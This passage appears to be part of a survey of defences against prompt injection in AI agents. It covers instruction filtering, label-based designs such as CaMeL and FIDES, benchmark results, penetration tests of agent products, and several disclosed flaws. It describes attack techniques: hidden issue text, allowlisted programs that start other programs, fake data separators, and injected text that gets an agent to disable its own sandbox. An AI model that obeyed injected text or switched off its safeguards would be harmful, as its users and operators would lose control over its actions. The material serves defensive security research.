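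### Cleaning text before the model reads it

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) remove every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it is malicious. This avoids having to infer the writer's intent, which filtering out only malicious instructions would require. They trained a small language model to label whether each word or part of a word belongs to such an instruction. In an email, for example, the filter removes a line asking the reader's AI assistant to forward bank statements but keeps a line asking the human reader to pay by Friday.

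The labelling model can't follow instructions itself, so an attacker can't simply order it to let an attack through. Das and colleagues trained one version on 4,000 ordinary examples. They trained another, CommandSans\*, with a further 5,431 simulated tool results that contained attacks. The starred version gave these results on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success, without and with CommandSans\* | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
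|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.0% → 0.7% | 88.7% → 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% → 0.8% | 79.4% → 74.2% |

A conventional detector, which blocks the agent as soon as it suspects an attack, stopped every attack in the same tests. But the agents then completed only 7% to 9% of ordinary tasks.

CommandSans did much worse on code. On BIPIA, another benchmark, its first version cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8% overall, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% for questions about code. It removed the instructions but left the malicious code beside them, as any cleaner that looks only for instructions would.

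Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent. The experts had the source code but not the trained model, and could see which parts of each email the cleaner removed. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time without the defence and 2.8% with it. One of 360 submissions succeeded without any explicit instruction to the assistant. The researchers then retrained the cleaner against the other successful attacks and report a rate of 1.7%. The experts could not attack the retrained version, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

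The cleaner sometimes changes harmless text too. In one test, its output exactly matched the original, attack-free text in 82% of samples. Small differences rarely matter in a summary, but a single missing character changes which file a path refers to.

Another approach is to remove text based on its origin, regardless of its wording. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested 37 models on forged messages, with and without removing all text that lacked a trusted signature. Removal stopped the forgeries on every model, as expected, since the models never saw them. Eight Anthropic models never fell for the forgeries in 14,613 responses across both conditions. Without removal, GPT-5.6 models fell for them up to 72% of the time. All the responses came from only 44 distinct prompts, so new wording might change these rates. Removing unsigned text also isn't an option when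 an assistant needs that text for its task, such as summarising a contractor's notes.

### Why stripping separators damages paths and addresses

An attack can mislead a model about where one piece of data ends and the next begins. Suppose a tool returns a list of comments, each with an author and text. A stranger posts a comment whose text imitates the start of a new entry, with a trusted person named as its author. The model may read this as two separate comments, even though ordinary software still parses it as one.

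*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this method against coding agents. The user asked for a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the agent ran a stranger's command that appeared to come from the maintainer. The agent was following the user's request throughout, so there were no stray instructions for a filter to detect.

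Programmers normally prevent such confusion by escaping separators, which works because a parser follows exact rules, but language models don't. In tests, six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, often treated escaped quotation marks as real separators and were also misled by characters that the data format doesn't use as separators. Choi and colleagues therefore tested a sanitiser that stripped a wide range of such characters from untrusted text.

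| Data | Attack success, before and after stripping | Ordinary questions answered correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 31–43% → 0–3% | 81–85% → 68–72% |
| Descriptions of web pages | 33–100% → 0–27% | 98–100% → 67–81% |

The sanitiser did this damage because paths and web addresses can contain characters that it strips. If it strips brackets, `budget (draft).xlsx` becomes `budget draft.xlsx`, which may not exist, and an encyclopedia address ending in `Mercury_(planet)` leads to the wrong page or to none. A path check at the sink avoids this problem because it can accept or reject a path without altering it.

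Choi and colleagues had more success with software that adds a fresh, random six-character code to every genuine field name and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. For JSON, this cut attack success to 3% or less. Most models lost little accuracy, though Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 81.2% to 74.1%. The method needs named fields, so it can't protect free text such as meeting notes.

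### Warning the model about risky tools

The tool descriptions that models read rarely mention security. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* examined 1,856 MCP tools and found explicit security restrictions in only 7% of the descriptions. The paper's defence, SpellSmith, adds them in three steps:

1. It estimates from a tool's name, description and schema which arguments might reach a sink, and what kind of flaw could result.
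2. It rewrites the description to name that risk and the requests the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to review the user's intent, the choice of tool and the arguments.

The researchers tested SpellSmith on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on their collection of disclosed server flaws. They measured the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without the review step | With the review step |
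|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

The review step accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. With the original descriptions, it cut attack success to 2.19% by itself. A detailed warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw, which suggests that the warnings mainly made GPT-4o more cautious in general.

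A more suspicious model may also refuse legitimate requests. The experiment didn't measure this because all 792 prompts were attacks, so a model that refused every tool call would have received the best possible score, 0%.

The SpellSmith tests also did not include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies a defence and revises failed attempts. The researchers used ten established styles of manipulative prompt and did not adapt them to the new descriptions. This matters for any defence that relies on a model's judgement, because altered inputs got past the model far more often than the originals in *ChainFuzzer*'s tests. The SpellSmith prompts also came from the user, so the results are weaker evidence of how the defence handles instructions hidden in a web page or file.

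#### The comparison with code repairs

The paper claims that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairing the code, at a much lower cost. Its evidence about repairs is that 4 of 41 patches (9.8%) left the flaw exploitable. SpellSmith's figure of 0.04% is a share of attack attempts rather than patches, so the lower number doesn't show that it is the better defence.

A patched server that blocks 999 of 1,000 attack prompts has an attack success rate of only 0.1%, but it counts as a failed repair because the flaw is still exploitable. By the same standard, SpellSmith repairs nothing, since every flaw stays in the server's code and anyone who gets a hostile argument past the model can exploit it. A correct path check, by contrast, refuses every path outside the folder, however the attacker words the prompt.

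Even a very low attack success rate may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them at 0.04% each would give about a 33% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but repetition can still help the attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small model that obeyed half of the injected tool calls at one level of attack, and estimates that resending a single prompt ten times would succeed 93.6% of the time.

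A fair comparison would run the 792 prompts against the original servers, the same servers with SpellSmith, and the repaired servers. The researchers already had the prompts and knew which repairs worked.

#### Warnings in other experiments

Other experiments also found that warnings help, but none came near 0.04%. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences across five models, using agents that work through a shell and tasks chosen because attacks often succeeded on them.

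| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Repeated reminders to follow only the user's instruction | 14.3% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 25.7% |
| Rewriting untrusted text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Two safety classifiers, tested separately | 43.8% and 44.0% |

The reminders raised completion of ordinary tasks by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Rewriting the text increased attack success for two of the five models. A developer who changes the underlying model should therefore test the reminders again.

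*NetInjectBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that manage computer networks. Without a defence, 82.5% of attacks led to an unsafe action. A safety prompt reduced this to 25.6%, marking untrusted text to 18.3%, and a review by a second model to 10.0%.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets a model choose the steps of a task but has ordinary software decide whether each tool call may go ahead, so it doesn't depend on a model to spot attacks. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of CaMeL's successors, explains how CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from and who may read it.

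Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Ana a summary of Monday's notes. The planning model might write this program:

```python
notes = read_file("notes/monday.txt")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("ana@example.com", summary)
```

CaMeL would handle it in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request, before anyone has opened the notes.
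2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the file and attaches labels to the contents that record their source and permitted readers.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the labels of the notes.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels of both arguments. The address came from the user, so the policy accepts it. The summary came from the notes, which is fine for the body of an email if Ana may read them.
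5. If both arguments pass, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it refuses the call.

If a contractor has hidden an instruction in the notes to open a credentials file, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for opening files and can't add a line to the program, so the most it can do is write a false summary.

Now suppose the planner had to find Ana's address in the notes:

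```python
address = ask_reader("Find Ana's email address", notes)
send_email(address, summary)
```

The planner's program is unchanged, but the contractor can now influence where the email goes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The labels can prevent it because the address carries the label of the notes. A policy that allows only addresses from the user therefore blocks the call, even though the address is well formed.

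### How FIDES keeps track of trust

CaMeL's planner commits to a program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner choose one step at a time. This is more flexible, but the planner could read hostile text between steps.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who might have written it. The confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result could have been influenced by anyone who wrote either, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

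writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana and Ben may read the notes, and Ben and Cleo may read the budget, only Ben may read a summary of both.

In a simple agent, the untrusted label from a single email would soon spread to everything the agent writes, like the taint marks described earlier. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to a tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call. If a tool result is no less trusted and no more secret than what the planner has already seen, the planner sees it directly.

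When the planner needs information about a variable's contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. Jacob and colleagues' two-model design relies on the same idea. FIDES records the type of the answer in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same email. The attacker may still control the yes-or-no answer, so it shouldn't determine anything as serious as whether to delete a folder.

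Ordinary software applies the policy before each call. The policy can require that the decision to send an email and the recipient's address come from trusted data, while allowing untrusted text in the body. A separate rule can require that every recipient is allowed to read the email's contents.

These rules cover data that the agent copies directly into a call, but they don't cover all indirect influence. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Ana a reminder if the notes mention a deadline. The address and the wording come from the user, but whoever wrote the notes decides whether the email goes out. Anyone who sees the email also learns that the notes mention a deadline. Costa and colleagues chose not to track leaks of this kind, because a rule strict enough to stop them would block almost every outgoing message after the agent had read anything confidential.

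### What labels add to format checks

A format check tests only the value itself, while a label also records where the value came from. This table shows three checks applied to a file-reading tool. The label policy accepts only paths that the user supplied.

| Path in the call | Source | Schema check | Folder check | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes/monday.txt` | User | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
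| `salaries.xlsx` | Notes | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| `../payroll/june.csv` | Notes | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../payroll/june.csv` | User | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| `budget.xlsx`, which the user asked the agent to look up in the notes | Notes | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

A file tool benefits from both the label check and the folder check because they fail in different circumstances. The salary spreadsheet is inside the permitted folder, so only the label check protects it. When a request for a file outside that folder comes from the user, only the folder check catches it.

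More detailed format rules don't close this gap. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes rules that software can derive from a tool's schema, such as blocking sensitive paths in any argument named `path`, `file` or `directory`. Such a rule would protect the salary spreadsheet only if someone had listed it as sensitive, and it would then also block the user's legitimate requests for it.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of labels. The user wants the agent to open whichever budget file the notes mention, so the path has to come from untrusted text. The system can reject the path and fail the task, ask the user to approve the path, or make an exception. If it makes an exception, the folder check is again the only protection, and an attacker can replace the budget file's path with that of any other file in the folder.

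The problem is worse when the untrusted text contains the steps the agent has to follow. A user may ask a coding agent to follow the setup instructions in a downloaded project, which means running commands that a stranger wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate the planner from the data. A sandbox suits these tasks better because it can limit what the commands do, wherever they came from.

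Precise labels can help in some of these cases. In the attack on coding agents, the user wanted to run a command from the maintainer's comment. If the tool labels each comment with the account that posted it, a policy can allow the maintainer's command and block the stranger's, regardless of the name in the text. This works only if software assigns the labels before a model interprets the comments.

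### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo when its policy checks were on. With the checks off, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text wasn't enough by itself.

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Both agents had to obey the policies, so these gains show that hiding text in variables recovers some of the tasks lost to the policies, but not how many were lost overall. With the checks off, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

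Choi and colleagues show the drawbacks of defences more clearly. They tested several defences on the same model, GPT-5.2, in a version of AgentDojo with 96 ordinary tasks and 108 data attacks of their own.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
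| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan first, then has separate agents carry it out | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Marks genuine field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each call against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The undefended agent completed 86.5% of ordinary tasks. Random codes lowered this to 83.3% and Progent to 81.4%. CaMeL's strict mode, the only defence that stopped every attack, lowered it to 36.5%, less than half the undefended rate.

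Das and colleagues cite a better result for CaMeL, saying the original paper reported that it completed 67% to 77% of tasks securely. Choi and colleagues used a different set-up and also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. Even so, the gap suggests that how many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on how strict the policies are.

The result for normal mode came partly from a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software did not pass on the untrusted label, so hostile values reached tools as if they were trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Like the path checks in earlier sections, label systems can fail because of a mistake in the code that applies a sound rule.

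In the same tests, ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 34.7% in Das and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o. The two teams used somewhat different versions of the benchmark, but the drop is large enough that a new defence can now score well on AgentDojo's older attacks while adding very little protection. Tests of current models need harder attacks, such as those that contain no instructions.

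### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES in 2026

Several projects in 2026 tried to make these designs more reliable or easier to use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has the firmest theoretical basis of these. It defines a small programming language for agents, with rules for how labels spread, and runs it on a formally verified interpreter. The work exposed holes in CaMeL's defences. The researchers also tested an agent written in the language on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but these are only one part of the benchmark, so the practical evidence is narrower than the theory. They still had to relax the defences for some types of task, though developers must state each exception openly in the language.

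*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. A rule might forbid the agent from sending an email after opening a credentials file. The software can check the whole plan because CaMeL's planner writes it in advance, whereas an agent that chooses each step as it goes has no complete plan.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents, where running it separately in each agent leaves the messages between them unrestricted. The researchers found that both the single-agent and multi-agent versions needed a full description of what each tool returns, because the planner must write code to handle a result it hasn't seen. They call this a modest, one-time addition, but it could be more work for people who connect many MCP servers, since only 234 of the 1,856 tools (13%) in the SpellSmith researchers'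 survey declared the format of their output.

*CapLite* (2026) offers a simpler design for small models, which may have trouble writing the programs CaMeL requires. The model lists up to ten tool calls before it sees any data. For tools that change something, ordinary code then requires each important argument, such as an email recipient, to match a value in the user's request exactly. If a call fails, the code cancels all later changes. Hostile data can therefore cause planned changes to be cancelled but can't add new ones.

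*CapLite* applies this rule to read-only tools when the argument is a destination, such as a web address. A path given to a file-reading tool apparently doesn't count as a destination, so a developer would still need a folder check to prevent LFI. *CapLite* also blocks any tool it can't classify as reading or writing from the tool's name and description.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also attaches labels for trust and secrecy. All of these designs have the same basic trade-off, because the system has to refuse, ask or make an exception when the user wants the agent to act on a value from untrusted text.

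### The missing comparison

A simple experiment would test the claim about strict validation by running the same agents against the same attacks, with and without strict checks at the sinks. None of the experiments described here does this for path and command checks, although several come close.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment on these defences. They tested two kinds of gate between an agent and the shell. One adapted Progent to break each command into parts and compare them with an allowlist based on the user's task. The other used CaMeL's principle and took its rules only from the user's request. They ran five models on the same 200 combinations of task and attack, with no gate and with each gate.

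| Model | No gate | CaMeL-style gate | Progent-style gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither gate clearly reduced attack success for any model. The Progent-style gate also cut task completion sharply, for example from 54.0% to 17.0% with GPT-4o mini.

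These results count against the claim if the scores are taken at face value, but the scores came from a language model that read a record of each run and decided whether the injected text had influenced the agent. An agent that tried to run a harmful command could count as compromised even if the gate blocked it. This may explain why attack success appeared to quadruple for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since it is unclear how a gate that only blocks commands could cause that much extra harm. The scoring model was also unreliable. In a sample that people checked, it missed 40% of the cases where they judged that the agent had complied.

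Nguyen and colleagues also use software to inspect the machine after each run for evidence of harm, such as a changed credential. In their main experiment, this inspection found successful attacks in 15.4% of runs, compared with 19.6% for the scoring model. It would also be a better test of the gates, but they still wouldn't be equivalent to strict validation. For example, one attack lowers a version number in the project's own settings file. An agent that maintains software has good reason to edit that file, so a check on the command or path may have no basis for blocking the change.

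*NetInjectBench* found that a fixed allowlist reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5.0%. But a fixed list doesn't account for whether an operator has approved a particular change, and the paper warns that the figure must be read together with its results for approved changes. The experiment also concerns network management, so it doesn't show how well a path check or a separate list of arguments would work.

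Costa and colleagues switched their checks on and off and found that the checks caused the difference in results. However, those checks tested where data came from, not whether a path stayed inside a folder or a command had a safe form. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) varies the schemas and error messages that agents receive under controlled conditions, but it studies agents' own mistakes rather than attacks.

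A useful version of the missing experiment would compare four groups: no defence, a defence for the model, strict checks at the sinks, and both together. It would show whether the model's defence still helps when the sinks have strict checks, and how many attacks pass even correct checks because they use a permitted tool in a permitted way.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) sets out three conditions for a valid test. The attack must actually reach the agent, the ordinary task must be possible in the test environment, and the measure of attack success must count the attacker's action but not legitimate use of the same tool. For file and command tools, the third condition means recording which files the tool opened and which programs it ran. Researchers should also let attackers study the checks and try again, and include tasks that need unusual but legitimate inputs,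 such as a file called `R&D (draft).txt`.

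## Penetration tests and attacks on systems in use

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran two penetration tests on proprietary products, along with the user permissions, cloud accounts and monitoring around them. They got their own code running on the servers behind both products, and published the results in May 2026. The controlled experiments, by contrast, used agents that researchers had set up themselves.

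A successful break-in is strong evidence that the controls in that deployment failed, but weak evidence about other products. If only 22% of proprietary agents were vulnerable, two chosen at random would both be vulnerable about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). These two weren't chosen at random. They came from the team's regular testing work, and a test that found nothing would have been less likely to lead to a paper.

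### An assistant that fixed bugs on GitHub

The first product was an assistant that helped developers handle GitHub issues. When someone with control of a repository applied a special tag to an issue, the assistant copied the repository to its own server. Its agents located the faulty code, proposed a fix, and could then write it. The assistant posted the result as a comment or a pull request, which is a proposed change for a person to review.

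The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate cloud copy isolated from customers. They say this access only saved time, because a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from outside. The copy used open-source models from 2025, so a current model might resist more of the injected text.

The assistant could run shell commands, and its developers had put real effort into checking them. The tool parsed each command and applied three rules:

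- The program had to be on an allowlist. The developers built the list from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, and left out programs they considered dangerous.
- A permitted program could not use certain banned options.
- The command could not use the shell's redirection symbols, which send output to a file, for example.

The testers still ran arbitrary code, because two permitted programs, a file-search tool and a text editor, could start other programs through little-known features. The developers had banned one such option in the search tool but missed another that did nearly the same thing. Building the list of permitted commands from common ones probably made such gaps more likely, since popular programs tend to have many functions.

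The paper also reports that the rules compared exact strings and that a command matching the allowlist skipped the denylist, so an attacker could add a banned command to a permitted one. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's earlier statement that the tool checked permitted commands for banned options. Better matching alone would not have removed the features that the developers had overlooked.

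Anyone who could open an issue could attempt the attack, but someone with control of the repository still had to apply the tag. That person might not see the attack, because GitHub's formatting can hide text on the displayed page but leave it in the raw version that the model reads. One fix would be to give the model only the text shown on the page.

The assistant was public and posted detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could also refine an injection's wording in a private project before using it against a valuable one.

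Another attack didn't require code execution. The assistant compared reported errors with the repository's code, but it often trusted the issue report when the two disagreed. An attacker could describe a false error and get the assistant to edit its own copy of the code to match, which then influenced the fix it recommended. The original repository didn't change until someone accepted that fix. A command check has little basis for blocking these edits, because editing the copy is part of the assistant's job.

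### From one bad command to internal storage

The assistant ran in a container. Through the faulty command check, the testers made the container connect to their own server, from which they could send it more commands. They then found that the container had access to internal cloud storage containing copies of other repositories registered with the assistant. If the container had held one repository and nothing else, the faulty check would have exposed only that repository.

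| Stage of the attack | What made it possible | A control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction reaches the model | The reviewer and the model see different text | Giving both the same text |
| A permitted program starts another program | The allowlist doesn't cover everything the program can do | A narrow function, or a sandbox that limits which programs can start |
| The container connects to the attacker's server | It can contact any address | A list of permitted destinations |
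| The attacker reads other repositories | The container has access to shared storage | Access to one repository per job |

Each of the last two controls works even if the command check fails. With both in place, the testers could still have altered or deleted the copied repository, but they couldn't have reached the other repositories through that storage.

The development team had assumed that its existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough, since it already hosted other applications. But the monitoring didn't flag malicious activity from a trusted internal service. The team also told the testers that users who tag an issue "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but users can't meaningfully consent to instructions that the page doesn't display.

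### A platform that ran any Python

The second product let customers build chatbots from a library of tools and publish them at a public web address. One tool ran Python code written by the model. Another let customers create their own tools by supplying an input schema and the Python code to run.

The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using a chatbot in production. This might be reasonable for risks to a customer's own chatbot, but customers can't secure the servers that the platform's owner runs.

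The testers acted as an ordinary customer. They looked only for ways to reach beyond the area meant for the chatbot, and didn't count being able to build a malicious chatbot as a flaw. When they asked for code that would give an outside server control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The custom tools also had a debugging page that ran code without going through the model, so a model that refused such requests would not have protected the platform.

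Inside the container, the testers found security certificates, settings that named internal services, and other information that could help an attacker extend the attack. The container could contact any outside address and had few limits on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Some files remained in storage after a container had closed, which created a risk that one customer could read another's files.

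Because the platform accepted any Python by design, its protection depended on isolation. Eykholt and colleagues didn't repeat either test with better isolation, so their results show how far an attack can spread without it but not how much a sandbox would have helped.

### What a second line of defence contains

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They advise running it under an account with few permissions, using the operating system to limit its file access and system calls, and allowing outbound connections only to approved services. They also recommend access rules that depend on the current task, for example on which user made the request and who owns the repository.

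| Control | What it can contain | What it can't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside it | Misuse of files and credentials inside it |
| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs | Damage to other projects and accounts | Harmful use of access that the task does need |
| Outbound network limits | Contact with an attacker's server | Leaks through an approved service |

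The bug-fixing assistant illustrates the last row. It needed to contact GitHub to post its results, so a list of approved destinations would have to include GitHub. An attacker could then try to get the assistant to put a secret in a public comment.

McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, makes a similar point about credentials. A sandboxed agent that legitimately holds a secret and can use the internet can still leak the secret. The article suggests two ways to reduce this risk:

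1. A separate program keeps the credential and adds it to the agent's network requests. The agent never sees the credential, but if it can choose the destination, it may be able to send the request, with the credential attached, to an attacker.
2. The separate program offers a fixed operation, such as listing a firewall's rules, and writes the whole request itself. The agent supplies only the permitted parameters and can't redirect the credential.

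Like the narrow command functions described earlier, the second design requires someone to define every operation in advance. A compromised agent can still misuse the operations it has. For example, an agent allowed to change firewall rules can make a harmful change without seeing a password.

*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers combined a flaw in the image processing of OpenAI's community forum with a flaw in the company's sign-on system to take control of several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then used one employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's internal code repository, which proved their access without exposing sensitive information to them. The flaws were unrelated to checks on an agent's inputs, but control of the account let the researchers use the repository access that the employee had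 already given Codex.

*Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another way sandboxes can fail, when a program outside the sandbox reads an agent's output. Similarly, in the Git attack described earlier, one tool wrote a settings file that another program then applied. McKerchar also notes that agents have escaped from sandboxes, and recommends running agents on remote machines, which are usually better separated from a user's files.

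Many users don't have a sandbox. McKerchar reports that Claude Code and OpenClaw leave their sandboxes off until the user enables them. Red Hat (2026) says that Claude Code's plug-ins run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. Installing a plug-in therefore gives its developer the same access as the user, however carefully the agent checks its own commands.

### OpenClaw's many allowlists

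Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 to see whether agent security had improved since their tests. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run shell commands, use a browser and work with files on its owner's computer. It is open source, but the researchers consider it relevant to proprietary agents because companies often copy or adapt popular open-source projects.

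OpenClaw had more layers of protection than either of the 2025 products. It used allowlists for plugins, tools and people in group chats, could run tools in containers, and scanned the add-ons that users installed. The project listed formal verification, or mathematical proof of correctness, for several components, but the repository is no longer available and the details are unknown.

These allowlists created a new difficulty because a rule could apply to the whole system, one agent, one session or one tool, and complicated precedence rules determined which one took effect. If an owner bans shell commands everywhere but allows them for one agent, the owner has to know which setting overrides the other to tell whether a particular session can run them. An automated audit may miss a mistake because each rule can be valid by itself while the combination permits something the owner didn't intend.

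By default, the main session also ran outside the sandbox, usually with the owner's permissions, so OpenClaw could edit its own code and settings. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an injected instruction could, in theory, make OpenClaw turn off its own protections. They regard this risk as a consequence of giving an agent the power to act as its user, so fixing individual bugs won't remove it.

A later flaw in another product shows that the concern is realistic. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text supplied by an attacker could get an agent to turn off its file sandbox without the user's approval. DeepSeek has released a fix. A sandbox is more dependable when the agent cannot change its settings, for example because a separate account on the computer controls them.

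### A web address that became a command

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, a coding agent made by Anomaly. The flaw resembled the command injections described earlier, except that the hostile value came from an MCP server instead of the model. When a developer signed in to a remote server, the server supplied the address of the sign-in page. On Windows, a helper package placed the address in a shell command without escaping it, so part of the address could run as code.

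The usual check for a sign-in address is that it begins with `http:` or `https:`. This check couldn't stop the attack, because an ordinary `https:` address could carry it in the part after the prefix, which the shell would interpret. Anomaly added the check in version 1.18.33, but the effective fix was an updated helper that quotes the address correctly. On macOS and Linux, OpenCode was safe because it opened the browser without a shell.

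The attack required a developer to start signing in to a server the attacker controlled. The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it and come under the attacker's control later. Someone had reported the helper's behaviour in 2023, and its maintainers had fixed it in a version that OpenCode hadn't yet adopted. In July 2025, researchers had also disclosed an almost identical flaw in another MCP program, mcp-remote.

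The security company Pillar Security reported the OpenCode flaw on 29 August 2026, and Anomaly released the fix on 28 September. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anomaly considered malicious MCP servers outside its threat model. Anomaly's security policy puts servers that users configure "outside our trust boundary". Anomaly did not request a CVE number or publish an advisory, so automated scanners don't warn users who still have an old version.

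Anomaly's position makes sense for a local server, which already runs as a program on the user's machine. It is less convincing for a remote server, because a developer who connects to one hasn't agreed to let it run programs locally.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) records an earlier flaw in which OpenCode automatically started a local web server that didn't require a login. Any program on the computer, or a website the user visited, could use the server to run shell commands.

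### Paperclip's missing permission checks

Paperclip is an open-source system for managing groups of agents. Its developers describe it as a platform for companies with no human staff. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reports three flaws that the company Oasis Security found in Paperclip.

The most serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-41679, scored 10 out of 10. Anyone could register without confirming an email address, then approve their own request for a powerful access key. Paperclip let only administrators create a company directly, but anyone with the key could create one through the import feature. An attacker could import a company containing an agent set to run a command of their choice.

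These agents were meant to run commands, so checking a command's form would not have addressed the cause. Paperclip fixed the flaw in version 2026.416.0 by requiring administrator rights to import new companies. The same version also fixed several other routes that lacked access checks and exposed internal information.

The third flaw affected Paperclip on a developer's own computer, where it treated every request as coming from an administrator. A malicious web page could use DNS rebinding to make the developer's browser send requests to Paperclip and run commands. Version 0.3.1 fixed this by checking the host name in each request. In both this flaw and the import flaw, Paperclip misidentified who was making the request.

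### Plugins that didn't match their pins

Coding agents can install plugins from online catalogues. A catalogue can pin a plugin to one version by recording that version's commit hash, a 40-character identifier that Git calculates from the content, so that the plugin cannot change after review. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins properly.

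The agents requested the pinned version from Git but never verified which version they had received. Under some conditions, Git treated a branch name as the pinned version. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could use this to make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a short fix in which the agent looks up the identifier of the code it received and stops if that differs from the pin. Similarly, a file tool must open the same file it checked.

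The four companies responded differently:

| Agent | Response as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it |

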